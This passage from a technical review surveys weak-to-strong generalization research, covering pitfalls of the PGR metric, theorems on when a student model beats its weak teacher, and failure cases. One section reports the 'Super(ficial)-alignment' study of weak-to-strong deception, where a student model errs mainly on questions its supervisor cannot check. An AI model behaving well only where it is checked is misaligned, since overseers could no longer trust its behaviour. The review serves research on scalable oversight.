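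PGR depends heavily on the pair of models, although it was meant to put results on a common scale. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Guo and colleagues, one student reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with its teacher's 72.4% and a ceiling of 79.9%. Another reached 74.7%, compared with its teacher's 66.9% and a ceiling of 80.4%. The PGRs are 0.81 and 0.58, although the method and dataset were the same and the second student improved more on its teacher's accuracy. A gap of 0.23 between two papers could therefore come entirely from their choice of models.

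Methods that improve the teacher also make PGR harder to interpret, because PGR measures the student's gain from the teacher's score. With the helper's background text, Sang and colleagues' teacher rose from 67.6% to 74.9% and their student from 82.6% to 84.8%. If the ceiling was 90%, the student's PGR was 0.67 before the change. Afterwards it was 0.77 measured from the original teacher's score, a clear success, but 0.66 measured from the improved teacher's score, which shows no progress.

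The student's pretraining matters too. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their teachers, but the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. Two students of the same size may therefore give different results because one has had more pretraining, whatever method the researchers use.

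A fair comparison would run every method on the same models and data, and tune each one equally carefully. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, and the GSM8K results show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a gain.

### Whether any method won repeatedly

These papers do not establish which method is best. Later groups have done some testing of OpenAI's confidence loss by using it as a baseline, with fairly good but modest results. EleutherAI's test was inconclusive. In the CIFAR-100 tests without correct labels, the confidence loss beat ordinary distillation on four of five pairs of models, by at most about 1.2 points. Neither group's tests reproduced the very large gains that OpenAI saw with GPT-4.

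Debate failed in one experiment and succeeded in another, and the two experiments trained their judges differently. Combining teachers worked well when each was a specialist but helped little when they were copies of the same model. For both methods, how the researchers set up the teachers seems to have mattered at least as much as the general idea. More accurate labels usually helped, though students often improved only a fraction as much as their teachers.

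## What did theorists prove about when a student outperforms its weak teacher?

A student that copied its weak teacher perfectly would repeat every mistake. To outperform the teacher, a student must depart from more of its wrong labels than its right ones. Theorists have proved that this can happen when the student is unable to express the teacher's errors, when similar examples contradict them, when they act like random noise in its training, or when training ends before the student learns them. Each proof rests on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

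### When the student cannot express the teacher's errors

Charikar and colleagues studied regression, in which a model predicts a number. They measured how far apart two functions f and g are by the average squared difference between their predictions:

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

E stands for the average over all inputs x. The truth is f*, the teacher is w and the trained student is s. The teacher's error is d(w, f*), the student's error is d(s, f*), and the misfit, d(s, w), is how much the student still disagrees with the teacher after training.

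The student's pretraining has already turned each input into a list of numbers, its representation, which stays fixed. Fine-tuning only chooses a simple function of those numbers, usually a weighted sum. Let V be the set of all functions the student could end up with. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- V is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in V is also in V. Weighted sums have this property.
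- The truth f* is in V, so some choice of weights would give the right answer everywhere. Theorists call this realizability.
- Training finds the function in V that is closest to the teacher.

The teacher itself can be anything. Under these assumptions:

d(s, f*) ≤ d(w, f*) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

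The proof is short. The teacher's difference from the truth is the sum of two parts, w − f* = (w − s) + (s − f*). Squaring and averaging gives:

d(w, f*) = d(w, s) + d(s, f*) + 2·E[(w − s)(s − f*)]

The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. To see why it isn't, imagine moving the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards the truth. V is convex and contains the truth, so the new function is also in V. Its distance from the teacher is:

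d(w, s) + 2t·E[(w − s)(s − f*)] + t²·d(s, f*)

This can't be smaller than d(w, s), because s is the function in V closest to w. When t is very small, t² is negligible next to t, so the middle term can't be negative.

Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. The teacher draws a wavy line whose overall slope is slightly wrong. The student learns the straight line closest to the teacher's, which removes the waves (the misfit) but keeps the wrong slope. The student avoids exactly the errors it cannot represent. If the teacher had also drawn a straight line, the student would have copied it perfectly, so the misfit and the gain would both have been zero.

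When V contains every possible weighted sum, the student could also move directly away from the truth and stay in V. The same argument then works in both directions, so the last term is zero and the student's error in the example is exactly 0.06. This probably explains why the gain in Charikar and colleagues' experiments was almost equal to the misfit, although the theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least as large.

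### What breaks when the truth lies outside the student's reach

The proof depends heavily on realizability. Suppose the true answer is always 1, the teacher always predicts 0.9, and the student can only predict 0. The teacher's error is 0.01, the misfit is 0.81, and the student's error is 1. The student disagrees with the teacher only because it can't predict anything else, and subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error would give an impossible error of −0.80.

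Charikar and colleagues proved a second theorem for cases where the true function is slightly outside V. If the best function in V has an error of ε, the bound on the student's error rises by an amount of order √ε, plus further terms when teacher labels are limited. Because of the square root, even a small ε can raise the bound considerably. In the earlier example, the teacher error was 0.10 and the misfit was 0.04. If ε is 0.001, the inequalities in the proof add 0.04 to the bound even with unlimited labels, raising it from 0.06 to 0.10. The student may still do better than its teacher, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, even though the best possible student would have only a hundredth of the teacher's error.

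This happened in some of their tests on predicting molecular properties. On ESOL, a dataset on how well substances dissolve in water, one teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

Teacher error minus misfit was still useful for ranking students. Charikar and colleagues trained the same student with eight different teachers and proposed keeping the version with the smallest difference. This rule picked the best student on two of the three molecule datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.00, when the best had 3.84. The rule also requires an estimate of the teacher's error, so it can't be used without some correct answers.

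The researchers also checked the theorem on small language models. One student, a BERT model with 110 million parameters, scored essays by learners of English. The other, a French model with 335 million, rated reviews of public services. The students' gains over their teachers again largely followed the misfit. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model, as the theorem assumes.

A large misfit can mean that the student did worse than its teacher, so a supervisor who sees only that the two disagree cannot tell whether the student improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their simulations, so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. They got the same reversal without swapping by pretraining both networks on very little data. The smaller network then learned the better representation, and the larger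 one did worse than its teacher.

### Extending the theorem to classification

OpenAI's language tasks were classification, where models give probabilities and the usual loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to this case in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The proof above is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and a similar inequality holds for a whole family of measures called Bregman divergences. One of them is the KL divergence, which compares two probabilities p and q:

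D(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the new theorem, the student's cross-entropy is at most the teacher's minus D(s‖w), averaged over inputs.

The guarantee requires the student to minimise D(s‖w), whereas ordinary cross-entropy training minimises D(w‖s), which is generally a different quantity. It also requires a convex set of classifiers, which the usual ones don't form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju dealt with this by training a blend of k classifiers on top of the student's representation, which adds an error of order 1/√k to the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the plain fine-tuning that OpenAI used.

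Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the theorem with the smallest GPT-2 as the teacher, the three larger GPT-2 models as students, and four of the datasets from OpenAI's released code. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had both more misfit and lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. If the theorem's assumptions held, the gain could fall short only by the small error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of the shortfall to a failure of realizability, because the students had a substantial loss even when trained on correct labels. When they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student can represent by construction, gain and misfit were closer.

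This is one of the most direct tests of these theories on language models. It supports the general relationship between misfit and gain, but shows the key assumption failing on fairly easy tasks.

### When similar examples contradict the teacher

The misfit theorem doesn't explain why a student would be unable to express its teacher's errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan gave one explanation, based on similarities between examples. In their setup, a teacher labels some examples, possibly wrongly, and leaves the rest unlabelled. One of their teachers was a simple rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled.

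The student can improve on such a teacher by correcting wrong labels and by giving good answers on reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. Both depend on the neighbourhood N(x) of an example x, which is a set of similar examples, such as paraphrases of a review. For a set of examples U, N(U) contains every neighbour of any example in U.

The central condition, called (c, q)-expansion, concerns two sets A and B. For every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B:

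P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

P(U | B) is the share of B that belongs to U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that has a neighbour in U. In words, any large enough part of B has neighbours in a proportionate share of A. For the theorem to apply, this only has to hold for subsets that the student's right and wrong answers could produce.

To see how this corrects errors, consider only the truly positive reviews that the teacher labelled. Let B be the 80% it labelled correctly, let A be the 20% it labelled wrongly, and let c = 0.8. Suppose the student gets 90% of B right and always gives a review the same answer as its paraphrases.

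1. The reviews in B that the student gets right have neighbours among at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of A.
2. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is correct for them too, because they are also positive.
3. The student is therefore wrong on at most 10% of B and 28% of A.
4. Its overall error is at most 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 13.6%, compared with the teacher's 20%.

Training rewards the student for copying the wrong labels in A, but doing so would force it to either treat paraphrases differently or get many reviews in B wrong.

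The theorem turns this into a bound that uses the student's disagreement with the teacher, which a trainer can measure. If α is the teacher's error rate and the student is perfectly consistent across neighbours:

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α·(1 − 3c/2)

With the numbers above, the last term is −0.04, and the student provably beats its teacher if the two disagree on fewer than 24% of the reviews. More disagreement makes this bound worse, whereas it improved the bound in the misfit theorem. The student should therefore match the teacher's labels as closely as it can while staying consistent across neighbouring reviews. It can't match all of them, because the teacher gives some neighbouring reviews conflicting labels.

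If a student answers paraphrases consistently and does well on labelled reviews, it must also do well on unlabelled paraphrases of them. The theorem requires the unlabelled reviews to have paraphrases among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones.

Earlier theories of this kind assumed that the student almost never changes its answer between neighbours. Lang and colleagues also proved versions for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, a more realistic assumption. They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with the keyword rule as teacher. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The student's errors below are from the worst of five training runs.

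| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c between correctly and wrongly labelled reviews | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error, labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on student's error, labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on student's error, unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error, unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

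The theory correctly predicted that the student would improve on the teacher for reviews labelled negative and not for those labelled positive, where it ended up slightly worse. But this test used only one dataset, and the teacher was a pair of keywords. Nobody can search every possible subset for the one that expands least, so Lang and colleagues used a random search, which may overestimate c. They also had GPT-4 write some of the paraphrases. A supervisor of a superhuman model could not easily run the same check, because it requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong.

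This account depends on expansion and on the student's consistency. Expansion fails if the teacher makes the same error throughout a neighbourhood, because then no nearby label contradicts the mistake. This might happen when the teacher relies on a spurious correlation. Shin, Cooper and Sala built on this framework in their work on overlap density.

### When the teacher's errors look like noise

The theories so far mostly assume that the teacher lacks some ability. Dong and colleagues pointed out that students also beat their teachers on easy tasks, where both models are capable enough. They explained this by the features, or input properties, that each model's representation captures.

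They give the example of recognising a car's brand. One model uses the logo, which is simple, and the other uses the car's shape, which is complicated. Either is enough to identify the brand. If the teacher uses the shape and has learned from a few unreliable labels, it will misclassify certain shapes. These mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos, so for a student that uses logos, they act like random errors and average out over many examples.

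The number of independent features a model needs for a task is its intrinsic dimension. Dong and colleagues write d_w for the teacher's, d_s for the student's, and d_sw for the overlap between them, which is 0 if they share nothing. The teacher learns from n noisy correct labels, and the student from N labels that the teacher produces. The part of each model's error that comes from the noise is proportional to:

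- Teacher: d_w / n
- Student: d_sw / n + (d_s / N) · (d_w − d_sw) / n

The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the features they share. In the teacher's other features, the noise is multiplied by d_s/N, so it shrinks as the number of teacher labels, N, grows.

Suppose the teacher uses 100 features and the student 50, with an overlap of 20, and n is 1,000 and N is 5,000. The teacher's error is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The student's is 20/1,000 + (50/5,000) × (80/1,000), or 0.0208, about a fifth as much. More labels from the teacher would barely reduce the student's error, because 0.02 of it comes from the shared features. If the overlap were 50, so that the teacher used all the student's features, the student's error would be about 0.05, still half the teacher's, because the student needs fewer features for the task.

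In practice, this suggests choosing a teacher that represents the task differently from the student. Dong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Goel and colleagues that found the same pattern in extensive experiments, where students gained less from teachers that resembled them.

The result depends on the assumption that noise causes most of the error and that both models' features are almost sufficient for the task. Dong and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning behaves like fitting a weighted sum of fixed features, and cite earlier evidence for this. Their experiments on simulated data, images and language tasks supported the analysis. But the theory has little bearing on a teacher that doesn't understand the task. A person judging a million lines of code would probably make systematic mistakes, and more labels from the same person would not average them out.

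### When training stops early

Medvedev and colleagues removed nearly every difference between the teacher and student except size. Both are two-layer networks in which the bottom layer is a fixed set of random features and only the top layer is trained. The student has many more of these features than the teacher. The researchers conclude that the student's larger size is enough to produce weak-to-strong generalization, without any pretraining.

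The teacher trains on unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its small size. The student starts from zero, learns the teacher's outputs and stops early. In the limit of a very large student, the network's function is a sum of patterns, some simple and some complicated. After training for time t, the student has learned this share of the teacher's version of pattern i:

1 − e^(−ψ_i·t)

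Here ψ_i is the speed at which the student learns the pattern, and simpler patterns generally have higher speeds. Suppose the truth is a simple pattern with a speed of 1, and the teacher's errors are complicated patterns with a speed of 0.01. At time 5 the student has learned 99% of the simple pattern and only 5% of the errors. At time 500 it has learned 99% of the errors too. If training never stopped, the student would reproduce the teacher exactly.

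Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. If always predicting zero would give an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's:

student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

A student's error could therefore be as low as 0.01 if its teacher's error is 0.1, but no lower than 0.64 if its teacher's error is 0.8, so students of poor teachers can improve proportionally much less. This limit applies to squared error in this kind of network, and results can differ in classification, where only the chosen answer counts. In another simplified model, Wu and Sahai found that students of a teacher barely better than guessing either succeed or end up guessing too.

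In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026), Oliveira and Paquette showed conditions under which a student reaches the limit, where its error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's. This happens if the truth consists of patterns of a single level of complexity, the teacher is large enough to learn them, and the student's training stops at a well-chosen time. Their formulas rest on a mathematical approximation that they did not prove for these networks, though it closely matched their simulations.

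Tasks that mix simple and complicated patterns are harder. By the time the student has learned the complicated part, it may have begun to copy the teacher's errors on the simple part. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, no stopping time suits both parts. Making the inputs ten times larger, with a matching increase in the teacher's size, reduces the teacher's error by a factor of 1,000. The best possible student's error falls by a factor of 100,000, less than the factor of a million that squaring the teacher's error would give.

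If part of the truth is too complicated for the teacher to represent, no choice of when to stop training reduces the student's error by more than a constant factor. The student can filter out the teacher's mistakes, but it "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". This is a serious limit for the problem OpenAI had in mind, in which the supervisor doesn't fully understand the task. A pretrained student might already have learned the missing part, but the student in this model starts without that knowledge.

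The student's gain here depends on stopping training early, and the right time to stop depends on how complicated the true function is. OpenAI's team could find that time only by checking the correct answers. Penalising large weights during training can also produce large gains. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, with this penalty, the student's error can have a better scaling law than the teacher's, meaning that it falls faster as resources grow. Results of this kind concern very simple networks, so they identify a mechanism that could operate in language models but don't show that it does.

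### Pretraining as a starting point

OpenAI's original explanation was that pretraining had already taught the student most of what it needed. Most of the theories above either assume a good representation or leave out pretraining. Two papers from May 2026 modelled pretraining more explicitly.

Yao and colleagues studied a task in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in the input. An input x is a list of d numbers, and the answer is f(v*·x), where f is a known function and v* is a direction the student has to find. The teacher uses the same function with a direction that is only partly right. In pretraining, the student sees unlabelled inputs, which vary most along one direction, and finds that direction with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. If that direction is close to v*, the student already has a good estimate of v* before it learns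 from the teacher.

They chose functions f that make v* hard to find from scratch. A student that starts in a random direction initially has a correlation of roughly 1/√d with v*, or about 0.01 when d is 10,000. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues showed that such a student makes essentially no progress, even when trained on correct labels, if the number of training examples grows in proportion to d. It therefore ends up worse than the weak teacher.

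The outcome changes if the student starts close enough to v*. Within a certain region, the teacher's labels pull the student towards the truth more strongly than their errors push it away. The main theorem bounds the student's expected squared distance from v* after T training steps:

E‖w_T − v*‖² ≤ a·(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)·(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + a small term

- w_T is the student's direction after T steps.
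- τ is the correlation with v* at the edge of the favourable region, so 2 − 2τ is the squared distance there.
- a is (1 − δμ/d)^T, which starts at 1 and falls as training continues.
- δ sets the size of each step, and G limits how much random variation a step can have.
- μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth.
- φ is the largest bias that the teacher's errors can add to a step.

As *a* falls, the bound shrinks from the starting distance to a minimum that depends on training noise and the teacher's bias. The student improves but levels off before it reaches the truth.

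The result depends mostly on the favourable region, and Yao and colleagues could guarantee only a small part of it. For three common types of function, the guaranteed part extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the true direction, so the proof covers only students that pretraining has already brought very close to the answer. The proof also bounds the student's distance from the truth without comparing it directly with the teacher's, so the student outperforms the teacher only if the teacher is further away. The simulations were more encouraging, with favourable regions of up to about 50 degrees. They also showed students slowly returning to the teacher's level when trained for too long, as in the early-stopping results.

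The broader claim rests on Yao and colleagues' tests of 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student learned from a one-billion-parameter teacher in the same model family, and the task was to judge which chat answers were more helpful or less harmful. Pythia began to outperform its teacher only after about the first 15 versions. Students tended to succeed when a simple classifier could easily read the relevant concept from their internal activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in results, and it predicted them better than the student's pretraining loss did.

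These language models are much larger than the models most of the theories have been tested on, and the tests are strong evidence that pretraining matters in practice. They are weaker evidence for the theorem itself, because the researchers checked its detailed assumptions only in simulations, and a similar pattern would follow from any theory in which pretraining improves the student's representation. The results are also compatible with the finding by Medvedev and colleagues that pretraining isn't always necessary. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that pretraining is the main mechanism in large language models.

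### Pretraining as a guide to where to look

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student starts with less information. In its model, a reward is the sum of scores for several tasks, and each score depends on one direction in the input, called a feature. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each feature from all d dimensions to a smaller space of s dimensions, and has given each task its own group of neurons. The teacher is a small network that has learned a single task well.

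The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of which lie in the smaller space for that task. The teacher scores these inputs, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores. Most earlier theories kept the student's features fixed, but here they change during training, as they do when developers fine-tune a whole model.

In their main theorem, Awano and Suzuki proved that about s^(3/2) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a fixed share of the relevant neurons to align closely with the correct feature, regardless of d. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from the full space, needs about d^(p−1) steps, where p is at least 3 and measures how well hidden the feature is. They also proved that the student keeps its features for other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning can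 overwrite these features when they resemble the new one.

In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the neurons that started with enough alignment and suitable settings reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct feature within 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. The neurons for a second task stayed aligned with their own feature at about 1.0. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not finished learning after 20 million steps, and neurons for the second task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong feature.

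The comparison favours weak supervision partly because the weakly supervised student chooses inputs in the space where the answer lies, while the other student gets inputs from everywhere. A student with correct labels for the same well-chosen inputs might do just as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that pretrained knowledge helps in choosing training examples than that weak labels are valuable.

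Awano and Suzuki also define success differently from OpenAI. They count the student as stronger because it learns the target task and keeps other abilities that the teacher never had. Their theorem doesn't show that the student outperforms its teacher on the target task, because the student's guaranteed accuracy there is limited by the teacher's errors. A PGR calculated on that task alone would not measure the student's other abilities.

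Awano and Suzuki's result depends mostly on the assumption that pretraining has already found the right smaller space. They base this assumption on other researchers' evidence that language models store concepts in this way. They tested their theorems only on simulated data. Their analysis also covers only the network's first layer, so it does not show whether the complete reward model would still score the other tasks correctly.

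## Where did the effect fail or mislead?

Weak-to-strong generalization can fail, leaving the student less accurate than its teacher. Researchers have seen this when the teacher labelled unfamiliar images, and have proved that it can happen when rare cases make up different shares of the teacher's and the student's data. The effect can also mislead, because a student that becomes more accurate may leak more private data than its teacher, or make many of its new mistakes on questions where its teacher could not notice them. Most of these results come from image classifiers and small language models.

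### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher always labelled the kind of question it had trained on. A human supervisor may have to label unfamiliar cases. For example, a radiologist used to one scanner may misread images from another.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, researchers trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label ImageNet-C, which has 19 kinds of corrupted image. A DINO student trained on these labels was less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds.

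They also used three datasets where the change arises naturally. The scores below are percentages of images classified correctly. RAVEN is the researchers' own method.

| Images the teacher labelled | Teacher | Plain fine-tuning | RAVEN with three teachers | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
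| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Plain fine-tuning recovered about 61% of the gap on ImageNet, but an average of only 1.8% on the three changed datasets. The high ceilings show that the student could have done far better with good labels. OpenAI's remedies helped little. The auxiliary confidence loss recovered an average of 2.8% of the gap, and bootstrapping recovered 6.7%.

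RAVEN makes use of the fact that teachers differ more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data:

1. The researchers train several copies of the teacher from different random starting points.
2. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, with equal weight for each teacher.
3. The student then trains on every example. Its target is a weighted average of the teachers' answers, and training adjusts both the student and the weights to reduce the disagreement between them.

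Without the second step, training could reduce the disagreement by giving most of the weight to whichever teacher resembled the untrained student. The most accurate teacher usually got the highest weight when the step was included, even though the method never used correct answers to set the weights. Accurate labels were probably easier for the student to fit.

RAVEN raised average PGR to 16% with three teachers and 19% with five or seven, leaving more than 80% of the gap. The researchers describe the three-teacher result as a 55% improvement over the best alternative, an equally weighted average of the teachers, but this is a relative gain over a PGR of 10%. Human experts also differ in more than their random starting points, and when the researchers used teachers with different designs or different training data, RAVEN recovered only about 10% of the gap.

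The failures were milder on language tasks, where plain fine-tuning still beat the teacher in all five tests on unfamiliar text. In one test, on product reviews from new reviewers, RAVEN raised PGR from 11% to 75%, but accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points because the teacher and ceiling were just four points apart.

In another test, the teacher learned to judge which chat answers were more helpful and then had to judge which were more harmless. Plain fine-tuning had a PGR of 22%, compared with 23% when the teacher had trained on harmlessness from the start. But the student in the first case had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden damage from the change.

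### When the mix of common and rare cases changes

A teacher's data may also contain the same kinds of examples as the student's, but in different proportions. In photos, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to rely on the background and then fail on a cow in the desert. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, because it usually holds but doesn't determine the answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when these unusual cases are more or less common in the student's data than in the teacher's.

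Their theory extends the work by Dong and colleagues on teachers whose errors look like noise. In the simplest case, the teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited teacher labels. Their errors are then proportional to:

- Teacher: p + (t − a)² · m
- Student: 1 + (b − a)² · m

Here *a* is the share of unusual cases in the teacher's training data, *b* is their share in the data the teacher labels, and *t* is their share in the test. The number *m* measures how different the unusual cases look to the teacher, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is.

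If *a* and *b* are equal, the student's error is 1, which is always lower than the teacher's. Now suppose that unusual examples make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the examples it labels, and 50% of the test. With *p* at 2 and *m* at 20, the teacher's error is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2, and the student's is 1 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.8. The student does worse than the teacher, and more labels would not help.

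This happens because a student that doesn't use the teacher's background features learns the teacher's average behaviour on whatever mix of examples it receives. That average behaviour is most accurate on the mix the teacher trained on.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with pairs of pretrained image models, training only the final layer of each. One dataset links types of bird to land or water backgrounds. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the student's gain over the teacher grew as its own data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on skewed data, the student consistently outperformed the teacher if its own data had the same skew, but balancing the student's data, a common way to reduce bias, made it less accurate and shrank the gain.

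Their remedy adds a second round of training after the usual one. It keeps only the examples on which the student is most confident, and uses this loss:

(1 − pᵍ) / g

Here *p* is the probability the student gives the teacher's label, and *g* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *g* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values of *g* reduce the student's penalty for confidently rejecting a label, so wrong labels do less damage.

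Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of imbalance. The mean improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. For accuracy on the group where a model did worst, the mean improvement was 21% on the bird dataset and 4% to 8% on two others. These are relative increases over plain weak-to-strong training, so they don't measure how much of the gap to the strong ceiling the method closed.

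The method also works partly by discarding rare cases. If the teacher trained on skewed data and the student's data is balanced, the examples the student is most confident about include fewer unusual ones, so the selected data more closely resembles the teacher's. This helped even the worst-performing groups in these tests, but it seems poorly suited to preparing a model for situations its supervisor has rarely seen.

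A student can also lose its advantage over its teacher when it is trained on more of the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives the numbers of labels at which a student switches between doing worse and doing better than its teacher. In some cases, the student does better in two separate ranges but not between them.

### When a second goal pulls the other way

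*Super(ficial)-alignment* examines a more worrying possibility, that a student behaves well where its teacher can check it and badly where its teacher can't. The researchers call this weak-to-strong deception, and they looked for it by giving the student two conflicting goals.

The main task was to pick the more harmless of two chat answers. A teacher trained on 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons, then labelled another 4,000 for the student. The researchers added a second goal in one of two ways. In the explicit version, an extra loss pushed the student further towards the more harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

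They then compared this student with one that had learned only from the teacher. An answer counted as lost if the second goal turned it from right to wrong. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave the correct choice a probability of at least 75% after training on correct labels. The deception score is:

lost answers that the strong model knows and the teacher doesn't / all lost answers

If the second goal costs the student 200 correct answers and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

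With reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, the scores were about 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as teacher. Scores were higher with stronger students and weaker teachers. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models directly on preferences, using only the teacher's choice of answer and not its confidence.

The researchers treated any score above 0 as a sign of deception, but that threshold is too low. If only the strong model knew the answers to 30% of the test questions, and the second goal made the student lose correct answers at random, the score would be 0.3. The researchers partly addressed this by checking how fast the share of such questions grew with the student's size. With the largest GPT-2 as teacher, the deception score grew faster than that share, especially in the explicit version. They concluded that stronger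 models are more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that a teacher is less confident and more often wrong on questions outside its knowledge, so its labels train the student less strongly to give the harmless answer. A second goal would then change the student's answers to these questions first, even if the student had learned nothing about its teacher's limits. The student may also have been unsure of these answers already, because its knowledge was tested on a copy trained on correct labels.

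The researchers tried training the student only on correct, confident labels, but deception scores did not fall. They suggested that the student might infer its teacher's strengths from the selection of examples. But this filter removes the questions the teacher doesn't answer correctly and confidently, so the student gets no direct supervision on them and even less training that counters the second goal.

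Bootstrapping, which puts an intermediate model between the teacher and Mistral 7B, worked better. It consistently lowered the score, though much of the problem remained. It probably helped because the intermediate model could answer some questions that the original teacher couldn't.

The researchers supplied the second goal, so the experiments do not show a model forming a hidden goal of its own. They also looked for spontaneous deception by comparing students trained only on weak labels with students trained on correct labels. The errors followed a similar pattern, but the researchers acknowledged that the students may simply have copied their teachers' mistakes. In either case, a supervisor who checked the student only on questions the supervisor understands would miss many of the errors.

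### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Accuracy is only one of the qualities that people want from a model. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a student could also surpass its teacher in four others:

- Fairness: predicting high incomes at similar rates for men and women.
- Robustness to unfamiliar style: judging the sentiment of text rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English.
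- Robustness to attack: answering correctly when someone has altered the text to cause mistakes.
- Privacy: not reproducing emails from the training data.

The teacher was a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters, and the student had 410 million. For each quality, the researchers tried training neither model for it, only the teacher, or both. They counted a quality as generalizing if the student did better than its teacher and the strong ceiling did better than the student.

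| Quality | Trained in neither | Trained in teacher only | Trained in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Even where the answer is "no", the student sometimes inherited part of the teacher's improvement. When the researchers trained only the teacher for fairness, the student also became fairer, but not fairer than the teacher. Training the teacher to resist attacks raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%, and the student improved too but didn't overtake it.

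The last column is weaker evidence of generalization than it appears, because the student also trained for the quality directly. The fairness training, for example, used a formula that penalizes predictions for varying with a person's sex. A supervisor who can write such a formula doesn't need a weak teacher to pass fairness on. The result for attacks also depended on the models, since robustness no longer generalized from a 70-million-parameter teacher even when both models trained for it.

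Privacy was the clearest failure. Given the beginning of a training email, the teacher correctly reproduced 18% of the continuation and the student 45%. Training the teacher for privacy reduced these figures to 14% and 44%. Training both models for privacy reduced the student's figure to 26%, still almost twice the teacher's.

This has little to do with weak labels. The student and teacher trained on different emails, so protecting the teacher's data did not protect the student's, and larger models tend to memorise more. Even the strong ceiling was no more private than the teacher, so privacy could not have met the researchers' definition of success. The result is still a useful warning that a student can beat its teacher on a task yet be less safe to release.

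### Why refining the labels may not be enough

Plain fine-tuning has often failed in mathematics. Shi and colleagues report that students did worse than their teachers when they had to answer without written reasoning. Their scores support this on the competition problems in MATH, where the student reached 11.4% and the teacher 14.6%, but not on the easier problems in GSM8K, where the student reached 27.2% and the teacher 23.8%. With written reasoning, the student still scored below its teacher on MATH.

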